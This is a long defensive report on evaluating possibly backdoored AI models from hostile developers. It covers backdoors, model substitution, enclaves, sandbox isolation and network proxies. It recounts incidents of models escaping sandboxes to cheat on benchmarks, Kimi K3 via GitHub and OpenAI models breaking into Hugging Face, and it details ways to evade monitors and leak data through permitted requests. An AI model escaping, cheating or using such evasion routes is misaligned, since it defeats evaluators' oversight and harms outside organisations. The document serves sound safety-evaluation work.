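A model can pass all of these steps and still have a backdoor. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer published. As the Directorate points out, it can't detect changes made before publication, which is when a hostile developer would have trained the backdoor into the weights. A safe format prevents code from running when the weights are opened, but it stores backdoored weights the same way as harmless ones.

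## Choosing where the model runs

Once the files have passed intake, the evaluator can run an open-weight model on servers it owns or rents. If the developer has not released the weights, the evaluator usually sends each question over the internet to the developer's servers through an API. A third option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents stay encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. The developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the questions, without either seeing the other's input.

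| | Evaluator's own servers | Developer's servers | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The evaluator | The developer | The developer, which sends a copy into the enclave |
| Who can read the questions | The evaluator | The evaluator and the developer | The evaluator |
| Who decides which model answers | The evaluator | The developer, question by question | The developer, before the test starts |
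| What the developer has to do | Release the weights | Offer a service | Take part in the test |

The last column gives the design, but how much of it holds in practice depends on who runs the hardware and who has read the code.

### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers rather than using Z.ai's API or a third-party host, so Z.ai could not read the questions or swap the model during the test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also avoided the developers' services when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists two advantages of private hosting: no data goes back to the developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the model.

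CAISI's arrangement still involved a cloud company. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a company can in theory see everything its computers process. But the evaluator can choose a cloud company with no ties to the developer.

CAISI also had to decide which version of GLM-5.2 to run. The full version, FP16, stores each weight in 16 bits, and a compressed version, FP8, uses eight. GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so this compression, called quantization, saves roughly 700 gigabytes of memory. It also changes the weights slightly, and Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that it might unintentionally affect a model's safety. CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users, judging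 by a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. The results are therefore most relevant to people who use the compressed model.

A badly configured server can make a good model look weak. To rule this out, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition). The match also indicated that compression had not weakened the model much. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) had used the same check that April, with only GPQA-Diamond.

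This check is useful even if the developer is hostile, because a faulty server is unlikely to match the published score by chance. It does not show that the model is as good as the score suggests, since the developer may have trained it on those public questions. If the scores had differed, CAISI would have had to work out whether it had made a mistake or Z.ai had exaggerated.

An evaluator who self-hosts the model also still depends on the developer's instructions. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings throughout, and on mathematics benchmarks it added a short prompt that Z.ai had written. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. An evaluator can at least read such a prompt and run the test with and without it.

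### What a developer can do during a remote test

A developer that receives the test questions can train later models to score well on them. A hostile developer could also train its model to underperform on them, hiding what it can do, or to behave safely only during the tests, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns. Either would mislead a safety evaluator more than an inflated score on a coding test would.

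A benchmark is hard to keep private when the model runs on someone else's servers. CAISI kept PortBench, its unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, hidden from Z.ai by hosting GLM-5.2 itself. But to score American closed models, CAISI had to send the tasks to cloud-based API services. Developers and evaluators commonly handle this with contracts and promises not to log the questions. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, accept that such promises may not prevent an accidental leak into training data. CAISI labels one outside benchmark "semi-private", meaning that a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks.

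Unpublished questions seem to give different results from public ones. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old, but on CAISI's set, which included unpublished benchmarks, it was level with a model about eight months old. Training on public tests could explain the gap, but so could DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks, because developers tend to report the ones on which they do well.

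The developer also decides which model answers each question. Cai and colleagues describe benchmark evasion, in which a provider checks incoming prompts against known tests, sends those that look like a test to the advertised model, and sends the rest to a cheaper one. A dishonest company would do this to save money, but a hostile developer could use it to show evaluators a harmless model and give its targets a backdoored one. Unpublished questions are harder to recognise, but the developer may still identify the evaluator from their account.

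### Detecting a substituted model

Most research on substitution concerns ordinary commercial cheating. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found widespread substitution among those it audited. Responses from one service's "GPT-5" matched those of GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper model.

Cai and colleagues tested the main ways of catching a provider that does this. The simplest is to ask the model its name, but this often fails if the provider has added a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA". A program trained to recognise each model's writing style can do better. In earlier research, such programs were about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate with larger and smaller models from one family. In Cai and colleagues' tests on original and compressed copies of the same model,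 accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Benchmarks also did little to distinguish compressed copies from the originals. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a widely used knowledge test, and its compressed FP8 copy scored 77.8%.

Another method is statistical. The auditor collects many responses from the service and from a genuine copy of the model, and calculates whether the two sets are too different to have come from the same source. A provider can defeat this by substituting only some of the time. If it sends a share *s* of requests to the substitute, the probability of any given response is

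P(service) = (1 − *s*) × P(genuine) + *s* × P(substitute).

As *s* gets smaller, the service's responses become harder to distinguish from the genuine model's. Cai and colleagues used a compressed copy as the substitute and set the test to accuse an honest provider 5% of the time. When *s* was 20%, the test also caught the dishonest provider only about 5% of the time, so it was useless.

Some services report the probability that the model assigned to each piece of text it produced. Comparing these figures with those from a genuine copy of the model is the strongest software check that Cai and colleagues found, and it can reveal even that the model has been compressed. However, differences in hardware and software add some noise, and a provider can withhold the figures. Four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 did not offer them.

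Later tests need only the text of the responses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of the service's responses against responses from a genuine copy of the model, and tries this method on compressed, retrained and completely replaced models. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for occasional substitution, which leaves a few responses that stand out individually. This helps separate substitution from the undisclosed settings that honest providers often use, such as a default instruction or a different degree of randomness, which tend to shift all of a service's responses together. API-TAIL detected low rates of substitution with a small number of queries and kept false alarms under control.

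The stronger methods all need a genuine copy of the model. This makes them much less useful against a hostile developer, because an evaluator who has the weights can test them directly, and one who doesn't has nothing to compare the service with. The methods can still help check whether a public service runs the weights the evaluator downloaded, if the developer doesn't recognise the check.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation

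An enclave could let an evaluator test a closed model without revealing the questions. On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced such a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first on a proprietary, frontier-class model. The evaluators were AVERI, a research institute that works on verifying AI systems, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

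The enclave's security depends on the chip. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

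The chip then signs a report, called an attestation, which contains hashes of the software in the enclave, from the firmware up to the application. Each party compares these with the hashes of software it already trusts, and sends its data only if they all match. Each party also supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

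1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud server. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special control over it.
3. Both parties request an attestation and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the questions to practise on.
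5. Each party uploads its real material through an encrypted connection.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network.
7. When both have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on.

PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the uploads and approvals. In the pilot, Google held the weights and sent them into an enclave with a single Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed these prompts before. AVERI's staff decrypted and scored the responses. Singapore's institute used its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first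 double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

A 2024 trial by UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined had much less at stake, because it ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five questions from a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that Anthropic could read the evaluation code. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) reports that the evaluators could see the model's architecture but not its weights. It also criticizes many proposals for secure testing for protecting only the model's owner.

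Enclaves don't slow a model down much. When Cai and colleagues sent a small model 64 requests at once, the enclave reduced its total output by less than 3%, although the loss was about 15% with one request at a time. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. Larger models will need enclaves that span many GPUs, which were not part of the pilot.

### Enclaves and a hostile developer

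Google volunteered for this pilot, and its partners had no particular reason to think it hostile. A hostile developer would be a harder test of the design.

The encryption protects the questions only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude. In the pilot, Google supplied the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that having Google sign and verify the report requires more trust in Google. The chip cannot fully replace that trust, because someone with physical access to a server can forge its attestations, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail*. They advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. Intel's response, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), says that its technology is not meant to prevent such physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that tightly guarded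 data centres are harder to attack this way, but the guards don't help if the attacker runs the data centre. So even if the developer is hostile, the assumption of no collusion can hold if an independent company runs the hardware.

The code review was incomplete even with a cooperative developer. Gemini depends on Google's proprietary code, and replacing that code with open-source components would have taken too much engineering. Some code therefore ran without anyone outside Google inspecting it or limiting it to the agreed functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this, which was reasonable with Google. But a hostile developer could use uninspected code to look for a way to send the questions out or to change the model's answers. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the exact operating system that ran in the enclave, although its source code is public.

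The assumption that the developer has supplied the right model fails most clearly. The attestation identifies the software, but the developer chooses which weights to upload, and none of the seven steps compares them with the weights that serve its customers, so a hostile developer could upload a harmless version. To close this gap, the developer would have to publish a hash of its weights and let customers check that the public service uses the same ones. Cai and colleagues consider enclaves the most robust defence against model substitution, but they say a main obstacle is whether providers will offer such checks.

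An enclave with independent hardware and fully reviewed code could still keep the questions secret from a hostile developer, but it would not show that the evaluator had tested the model the developer gives to other people.

### What self-hosting leaves out

Evaluators cannot host a closed model if its developer won't hand over the weights, and even an open-weight model's weights may not be available when they want to test it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23. The two agencies said they ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". As a result, their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark and had a wider margin of error than usual. UK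 AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were out.

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, but there are 2.8 trillion of them, according to TechInformed. At one byte each, they would fill 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, compared with nine for GLM-5.2. Fewer evaluators can afford that many, and those who can't may have to go back to using somebody else's servers.

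An article in Just Security that favours restrictions on Chinese models agrees that running them on American hardware stops data from flowing to China and prevents anyone in Beijing from manipulating the API. It argues that this is not enough, given how complex the models are, and a backdoor in the weights would indeed be downloaded with them.

A self-hosted test also reveals little about the service that ordinary customers use. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without adding outside filters, because a company hosting the model itself would get it that way. Z.ai's own service could add filters, use different hidden instructions or move to a newer version without notice. A hostile developer could also release harmless weights and serve backdoored ones to its customers, and no test of the downloaded weights would detect that.

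## Sandboxing the commands the model issues

The commands a model issues run wherever the evaluator's harness sends them, regardless of where the model's weights are. If they run on a researcher's own laptop, a single tool call can read the researcher's files and passwords. They should run in a sandbox that contains nothing worth stealing and has as few ways out as the test allows.

### A tool call, to the sandbox and back

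UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for its free harness Inspect, includes an example in which a model has to find out whether a folder contains a file named bar.txt. The model replies with a tool call naming a file-listing tool and the folder. Inspect runs the tool's code, a short Python function that the evaluator wrote. That function calls `exec()` to pass a file-listing command to the sandbox. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, which Inspect adds to the conversation and sends to the model.

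A tool's code runs in Inspect's process, outside the sandbox. Only the commands and operations it sends through `exec()` and a few similar functions run inside the sandbox. If a badly written tool acts on the model's text directly, it does so on the evaluator's machine, even when the evaluator has set up a sandbox.

Inspect also limits the size of command output. By default, it keeps only the last 10 megabytes and drops the rest without reporting an error, so the text that reaches the model may be incomplete.

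### Why the harness stays outside

Inspect sends only the model's commands into the sandbox, while the model and the harness stay outside. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, an announcement from August 2025, gives security as one reason for this design, since nothing starts in the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. The sandbox also doesn't need the weights, the scoring code or the credentials for reaching the model, so an agent that takes it over completely won't find them there. The separation also lets the evaluator swap a container for a virtual machine without changing the model. Each attempt at a task gets a new sandbox.

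But the harness still has to read whatever the sandbox returns. UK AISI warned that agents might in future target Inspect itself with injection attacks, which trick a program into running data as code. A successful attack would bypass the sandbox. At the time, UK AISI was mainly concerned about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, so it could reasonably leave this problem for later. An evaluator who presumes hostility has less time to address it, because a hostile developer could search Inspect's public code for a flaw and train the model to exploit it.

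METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has planned for a compromised harness. Its Hawk software runs Inspect evaluations on a cluster, a group of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. *Isolation Levels*, METR's guide to Hawk's settings, tells developers to assume that a task's code can bypass every check the harness makes. Kubernetes therefore checks each new sandbox itself and rejects any that would have privileges outside an approved list. METR acknowledges that this protection is partial, since a compromised harness with enough permissions could still change the network rules.

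### Tools, host and network

UK AISI describes isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model's commands from escaping the sandbox into the host machine. Network isolation controls which other systems, including the internet, the sandbox can contact. Strength on one axis doesn't make up for weakness on another. For example, a well-built virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the host, but an agent inside it can still send out any data it has been given.

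The toolkit has three plugins. The Docker Compose plugin runs one or more containers and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin handles more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin runs virtual machines, and UK AISI intends it for high-risk evaluations. UK AISI uses all three and has helped CAISI, METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, adopt its sandboxes.

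By November 2026, Inspect's documentation listed eight kinds of sandbox. One of them, "local", provides no isolation. Hawk blocks it because it would give the agent's commands access to the harness's files and credentials.

### Which kernel receives the commands

To open a file or send data over a network, a program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a system call. Whoever takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it, so the main difference between types of sandbox is which kernel receives the agent's system calls.

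| Sandbox | Kernel that receives the system calls | What still protects the host if the agent takes over that kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's own | Nothing |
| gVisor | A substitute that runs as an ordinary program on the host | The host's kernel |
| MicroVM | The sandbox's own | The hypervisor |
| Full virtual machine | The sandbox's own | The hypervisor |

Ordinary containers are fast and convenient because their programs use the host's kernel directly. But the same kernel is also supposed to isolate those programs from the rest of the machine, so one serious kernel flaw can expose the host and every other container on it.

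gVisor gives the programs it runs an imitation of the host's kernel, so an attack written for the real kernel reaches the imitation instead. OpenAI used it in 2021 to run programs written by its Codex model. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), containers such as Docker's can share the host's resources, which could let a malicious container compromise the host. METR warns that gVisor can look less secure than it is, because some of its imitation features appear dangerously open from inside the sandbox. It advises evaluators to judge an escape by whether the agent reached the host.

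MicroVMs and full virtual machines provide the same kind of boundary. A microVM leaves out most of the hardware that a full virtual machine imitates, so it starts faster and gives an attacker less code to attack. Hawk supports two kinds of microVM, Nitro and Kata.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. By that standard, gVisor alone is not enough, and an evaluator who presumes hostility has good reason to use a virtual machine whenever the task allows.

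### METR's "strict" setting

As of December 2026, Hawk had two levels of isolation, "standard" and "strict". A standard sandbox was usually an ordinary container. It started without internet access, but access could be requested in the task's own files. Standard was the default unless the people running that copy of Hawk had chosen strict.

Strict stops programs from gaining privileges they didn't start with, and leaves even root, the administrator account, with only a few of its usual powers. It limits what the sandbox can contact to what the evaluator's configuration allows, and the task can't add to that. It also moves the sandbox off the host's kernel, to a Nitro microVM if that copy of Hawk uses Nitro for strict, and otherwise to gVisor.

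An evaluator who requests "strict" can easily get a weaker boundary than expected. Even where "strict" normally means Nitro, Hawk runs some sandboxes on gVisor, including any with a storage volume attached, and logs the reason. To be sure of a separate kernel, the evaluator has to request Nitro or Kata by name.

If Hawk can't apply one of the strict controls, it stops the evaluation with an error. It refuses any task that requests internet access when the evaluator has allowed none, sets its own name server, or adds new test items while running. It also refuses tests in which a person does the task, because strict leaves that person no way to log in. If an evaluator explicitly asks for strict, Hawk also rejects any test item that has no sandbox. These refusals are inconvenient, but with a hostile model, losing a run is much better than discovering afterwards that a control was missing.

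METR reports that most tasks run unchanged under strict. On Nitro, the exceptions include 32-bit programs, browsers that try to build their own sandbox, and debuggers that attach to a program they didn't start. Processor time, memory and disk space are fixed, so a task that briefly needs more will fail. Kata has no GPU support either. It can be much slower on its more restrictive networks, where each program must wait for Hawk to record its start. In one METR test, a loop started about 35 programs a second with this recording and about 410 without it. Kata also shuts down a virtual machine once about 8 gigabytes of data have moved in and out.

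These limits can interrupt an evaluation or distort its result. If a hacking exercise depends on a 32-bit program, a capable model may fail it on Nitro and look weaker than it is. METR recommends a small trial run first, which should catch many such problems.

Strict also leaves off two common precautions, running the agent without the root account and making the sandbox's system files read-only, because most tasks aren't built for them. METR describes the limits of the whole arrangement: "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does."

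### Tasks and models that need GPUs

None of Hawk's stronger sandboxes can give a task access to a GPU, so strict rejects any task that requires one. The evaluator can override this, but the part of the sandbox that uses the GPU then runs as an ordinary container, and the agent's system calls go to the host's kernel. The other strict controls still apply. METR suggests compensating by cutting off the internet, monitoring more closely, having people approve the agent's actions, or using machines reserved for that work.

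This exception concerns GPUs that the agent's commands use, for example when the task is to train a small model. A large hostile model also needs GPUs for its own inference, but these are normally in a separate server that doesn't run its commands.

That server still has to withstand malicious code in the model's files. If the serving software runs in an ordinary container, only the server's kernel separates that code from everything else on the machine. Running the model, the harness and the sandbox on one GPU server saves money but is the riskiest arrangement, because an escape from the container could reach all three.

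The missing boundary is a limit of Hawk's sandboxes, not of GPUs. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines with GPUs attached, so an evaluator can use a whole rented machine as the sandbox, run nothing else on it, and let it connect only to the harness. This gets harder as models grow. Kimi K3's weights need 35 GPUs, which would take up five machines if each holds eight, and the evaluator would have to isolate all five and the network that joins them.

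### How often models escape from weakened containers

In March 2026, UK AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether models can get out of containers. Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute, put each container inside a virtual machine and hid a secret string in a file outside the container. A model passes if it returns the exact string. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine and can't reach the institute's systems.

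The benchmark has 18 tasks. Each contains a known weakness that the researchers deliberately added, such as a careless setting or an unpatched flaw in the kernel. An expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to solve them. The researchers tell the model that it is in a container and that its goal is to escape, but not what the weakness is. Nobody monitors the model, and it doesn't have to hide its actions.

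In the first round, each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both did well at the two easiest levels and succeeded 40% of the time at level 3, but no model solved a task at level 4 or 5. GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI, succeeded in 16% of its attempts. Larger token budgets raised success rates, and many attempts cost only about a dollar.

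Those scores were soon out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so some of the improvement came from the larger budget. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model had crashed it while trying to break out. An evaluator of a hostile model should therefore find out why a sandbox crashed before restarting it.

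UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that every successful escape in the first round used a weakness that was already public. The benchmark doesn't show that these models can escape from a carefully configured container with current security updates, and it doesn't test virtual machines. But careful configuration is difficult. While the benchmark was being built, models found four unintended ways to the secret, which the researchers had to close. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

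Chinese open-weight models are probably catching up with these scores. If the eight-month lag that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro also holds for escape skills, an open-weight model would reach Mythos Preview's level around December 2026. This is a rough estimate, but an evaluator choosing a sandbox now should not rely on the lower scores from the first round.

### Checking the sandbox before the model arrives

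An evaluator also needs to know whether a sandbox works as intended. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 small Python programs that test this without a model. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, and 17 test whether code can change files or their permissions. Eight try to contact the outside world, for instance by email or cloud storage. The other seven cover dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine.

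The researchers tried the programs on Dyff, an evaluation platform that uses gVisor and blocks outside connections. Dyff denied all eight attempts at outside contact and all seven dangerous operations. But the tests could read the sandbox's environment variables (settings a system passes to its programs), some of which contained keys and network addresses. The researchers then reviewed whether the sandbox needed them. On an ordinary research laptop, every attempt at outside contact succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

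Some of the results are indirect because Rabin and colleagues, to avoid damage, often checked whether code had permission to do something harmful instead of doing it. The suite also tests ordinary operations, not attacks on the kernel, so a sandbox could pass every test and still have weaknesses of the kind SandboxEscapeBench measures.

A basic network check can also find nothing wrong when a sandbox blocks most of the internet but leaves one site reachable, because the check may try a different site. Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, had a sandbox like this when it tested Kimi K3.

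### Did Kimi K3 escape from an AISI sandbox?

On August 7, 2026, The Straits Times published *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report that Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox "from the British government's AI Security Institute". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had left test environments and hacked outside organisations, so the report seemed to describe another such incident.

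Frontier's own account, in the passages quoted in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), is less dramatic. The company reports that the sandbox blocked most websites but not GitHub, a site for sharing code. GitHub was on an allowlist of sites meant for installing and updating software. Kimi K3 discovered that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's public files and read the answer. The model didn't exploit a flaw in the container or attack anyone.

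UK AISI also objected to the description. According to an updated version of the Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2026), Frontier ran the test independently, using the institute's free software. A spokesperson for the institute said the tool had no "inherent vulnerability", the problem came from how Frontier had configured it, and the company had offered no evidence for its claims. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute told WIRED the claims were "inaccurate and irresponsible". Frontier replied that it had not intentionally enabled internet access. Moonshot did not immediately comment. Frontier's test was separate from the one that UK AISI and CAISI published in July.

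Both sides could be right about the configuration. If an evaluator supplies no settings for a Docker sandbox, Inspect creates one without network access. But a custom settings file replaces that default, and Docker's own default allows outgoing connections, so evaluators who write their own file have to turn the network off themselves, according to UK AISI's documentation as of November 2026. An evaluator could miss this and open the internet by accident. That mistake can't fully explain Frontier's case, though, because a sandbox that blocked most sites and allowed a few must have had some kind of filter.

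Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that the episode showed Kimi K3 lacked the internal guardrails of other models. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) gives the reasoning that the American models in the earlier incidents were unreleased or had deliberately weakened safeguards, while anyone can download Kimi K3. The point about availability is fair, but the evidence about guardrails is weak. Frontier also argued that any sufficiently capable agent would find such a route, and if so, taking it is little evidence about Kimi K3 in particular. The published accounts don't compare Kimi K3 with other models in the same sandbox.

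There is also no sign that Moonshot planned this. The model cheated by looking up answers to a test, but it did not send out data or sabotage anything. In UK AISI's terms, the failure was in network isolation. This provides no evidence about whether the container would have withstood an attack, because Kimi K3 never needed to attack it.

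## Cutting and filtering network access

A filter like the one that let Kimi K3 reach GitHub is one of several ways to limit a sandbox's network access. How much access a test needs depends on the task. The table lists the settings from strictest to loosest.

| Setting | What the agent's commands can contact | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Physically disconnected machines | Only each other | Anything the evaluator can load beforehand, such as question sets and coding tasks with all their packages |
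| Sandbox with no network card | Nothing | The same, but on ordinary connected servers |
| Services that reach only each other | Other containers in the same test | Attacks on a practice target, or work with a simulated mail server or website |
| Named hosts through a proxy | A few real sites | Tasks that install packages or download public code |
| Open internet | Any public site | Live web research |

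Physical disconnection is the only setting that doesn't rely on network software working correctly. It also covers the harness and the server that runs the model, which usually stay connected in the other four settings. The evaluator brings in the weights and tasks on a disk and takes the results out the same way. That rules out most rented cloud machines, and a very large model would need several GPU machines in the closed room. The disk that carries results out can also carry a malicious file to the next computer that reads it.

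Removing the network card takes much less work. METR's Hawk does this by default for a strict Nitro sandbox that uses no network. The agent's commands then have no card to send anything through, and the evaluator has no filter to misconfigure. The harness still delivers commands and reads files through a separate channel.

In the middle setting, the evaluator puts several containers on a private network. One might run the agent and another a deliberately vulnerable web server for it to attack. A third can hold the answers with its network turned off completely, so the agent can't reach it even if the rest of the test goes online.

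### Deny by default

Hawk blocks every connection that nobody has explicitly allowed. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a sandbox with no network settings can contact only the cluster's name server and the other containers in its own test. METR requires this for cyber evaluations. A list of forbidden sites would not stop a hostile developer, who can register a new site in minutes. If an evaluator forgets to allow a site that a task needs, the task fails and somebody notices the mistake.

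Under the strict setting, the evaluator has to give each host's exact name. For example, allowing Hugging Face's short address doesn't allow access to the separate servers that store its files. Listing every host is tedious, but allowing every address under a domain would be risky, because many hosting services let any customer create an address under the service's domain.

Hawk's proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays the sandbox's web traffic, limits what the agent can ask a named host to do. It accepts only three types of request (GET, HEAD and OPTIONS), which are meant for reading, and allows at most one byte of attached data. It makes an exception for GitHub and two similar sites so that an agent can copy a code repository, but not send changes back. The evaluator can also restrict a host to certain paths, such as one organisation's repositories. Such a rule might have kept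 Kimi K3 away from the benchmark's files while letting it install software from GitHub.

Hawk also blocks access to the evaluator's internal network, including the cloud company's metadata service, which issues temporary credentials to programs on its machines. The proxy refuses to connect to a permitted domain that resolves to a private address. A domain's owner decides which address it resolves to, so without this check a developer who owned a permitted domain could point it at the evaluator's systems.

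Simultaneous runs can't contact each other either. Otherwise, one agent could pass answers to another, and their results would not be independent. Hawk enforces this only on the sending side, and METR warns against assuming that anything else separates the runs.

These rules apply to the sandbox, not the harness. The harness has open internet access because it has to call the model and install packages, so an agent that took it over would have that access too. Some model providers also offer web search or code execution on their own servers, where Hawk's network rules have no effect. METR advises evaluators to treat turning on these tools as granting network access, and to leave them off in high-risk tests that aren't about them.

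Hawk doesn't test its own network isolation before a run. METR tells evaluators to read the final settings and confirm that they allow only the intended hosts. As a second check, evaluators could run programs that try to contact the outside world, like the eight in SandboxEval.

### A package download and a refused upload

Suppose an evaluator lets an agent reach two hosts: pypi.org, which lists Python packages, and files.pythonhosted.org, which stores them. The agent runs pip, Python's package installer, to get a package for its task.

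Hawk has put the proxy's address in the sandbox's settings, so pip sends the proxy a GET request for the package's page on pypi.org. Web traffic is normally encrypted all the way to the site, but Hawk also makes programs in the sandbox trust certificates that the proxy issues, so the proxy can decrypt the request. It finds pypi.org on the list, sees that the request is a GET, looks up the site's address and checks that the address is public. Then it opens its own encrypted connection to the site and passes the page back to pip.

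The page links to a file on files.pythonhosted.org. Pip requests the file, the proxy makes the same checks, and the installation goes ahead. The proxy logs the method, host, path and result of each request. If the evaluator had allowed only pypi.org, the second request would have failed.

If the agent tries to upload a file of stolen passwords to pypi.org, it will normally send a POST request with the file attached. The proxy checks the method and refuses the request without contacting the site. The agent also can't get around the proxy by using a program that ignores the sandbox's settings, because that program can't reach the named hosts. The log can lose records, but that doesn't affect whether the proxy refuses the request.

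Kata, one of Hawk's two microVMs, uses a different proxy for its restricted networks. This proxy blocks attempts to send code to GitHub but doesn't stop uploads to other permitted hosts, so an evaluator worried about exfiltration has good reason to prefer Nitro.

### What a permitted request can carry out

METR documents that even the stricter proxy restricts only the type of request, "not what a path, query or header can carry out". When the agent asks to read a page, it writes the page's address and can include any text in it, such as a password. The site's operator receives that text even if the page doesn't exist.

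A site like pypi.org would record the password in the logs of an organisation that isn't looking for it, but if the developer runs the site, the developer receives the password directly. An evaluator might allow a developer-run site for an ordinary reason, perhaps because it hosts the model's documentation or a package the model needs. The developer can also change the site's content during the test to send the model new instructions or a trigger.

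A developer can also recognise an evaluator by its network address. METR notes that all outgoing traffic from one copy of Hawk comes from a single public address. Once a developer has identified that address, it can send the evaluator different files from the ones other visitors get. Copying the developer's files into the sandbox before the test avoids these problems.

Open internet access removes most of the remaining protection. In some of Hawk's sandboxes, traffic then bypasses the proxy, which leaves no request log. In a Nitro sandbox without a network card, the proxy still records each connection's destination and size, but the sandbox can send data to any public site.

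### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a package proxy and broke into Hugging Face. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI concludes that the models were trying to cheat on the test. No hostile developer had planted the behaviour, but the incident is still useful to evaluators who presume hostility because OpenAI had cut off direct internet access and left open only the proxy, which many coding tests need.

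The test was ExploitGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions designed to measure whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack (Willison 2026). OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it turned off the safeguards that normally stop customers from using them for hacking. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part.

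When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called the test environment "highly isolated". The sandboxes could install packages only through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory fetched packages from public sites and kept copies, so it had internet access, and the sandboxes could send it requests. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, including a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf.

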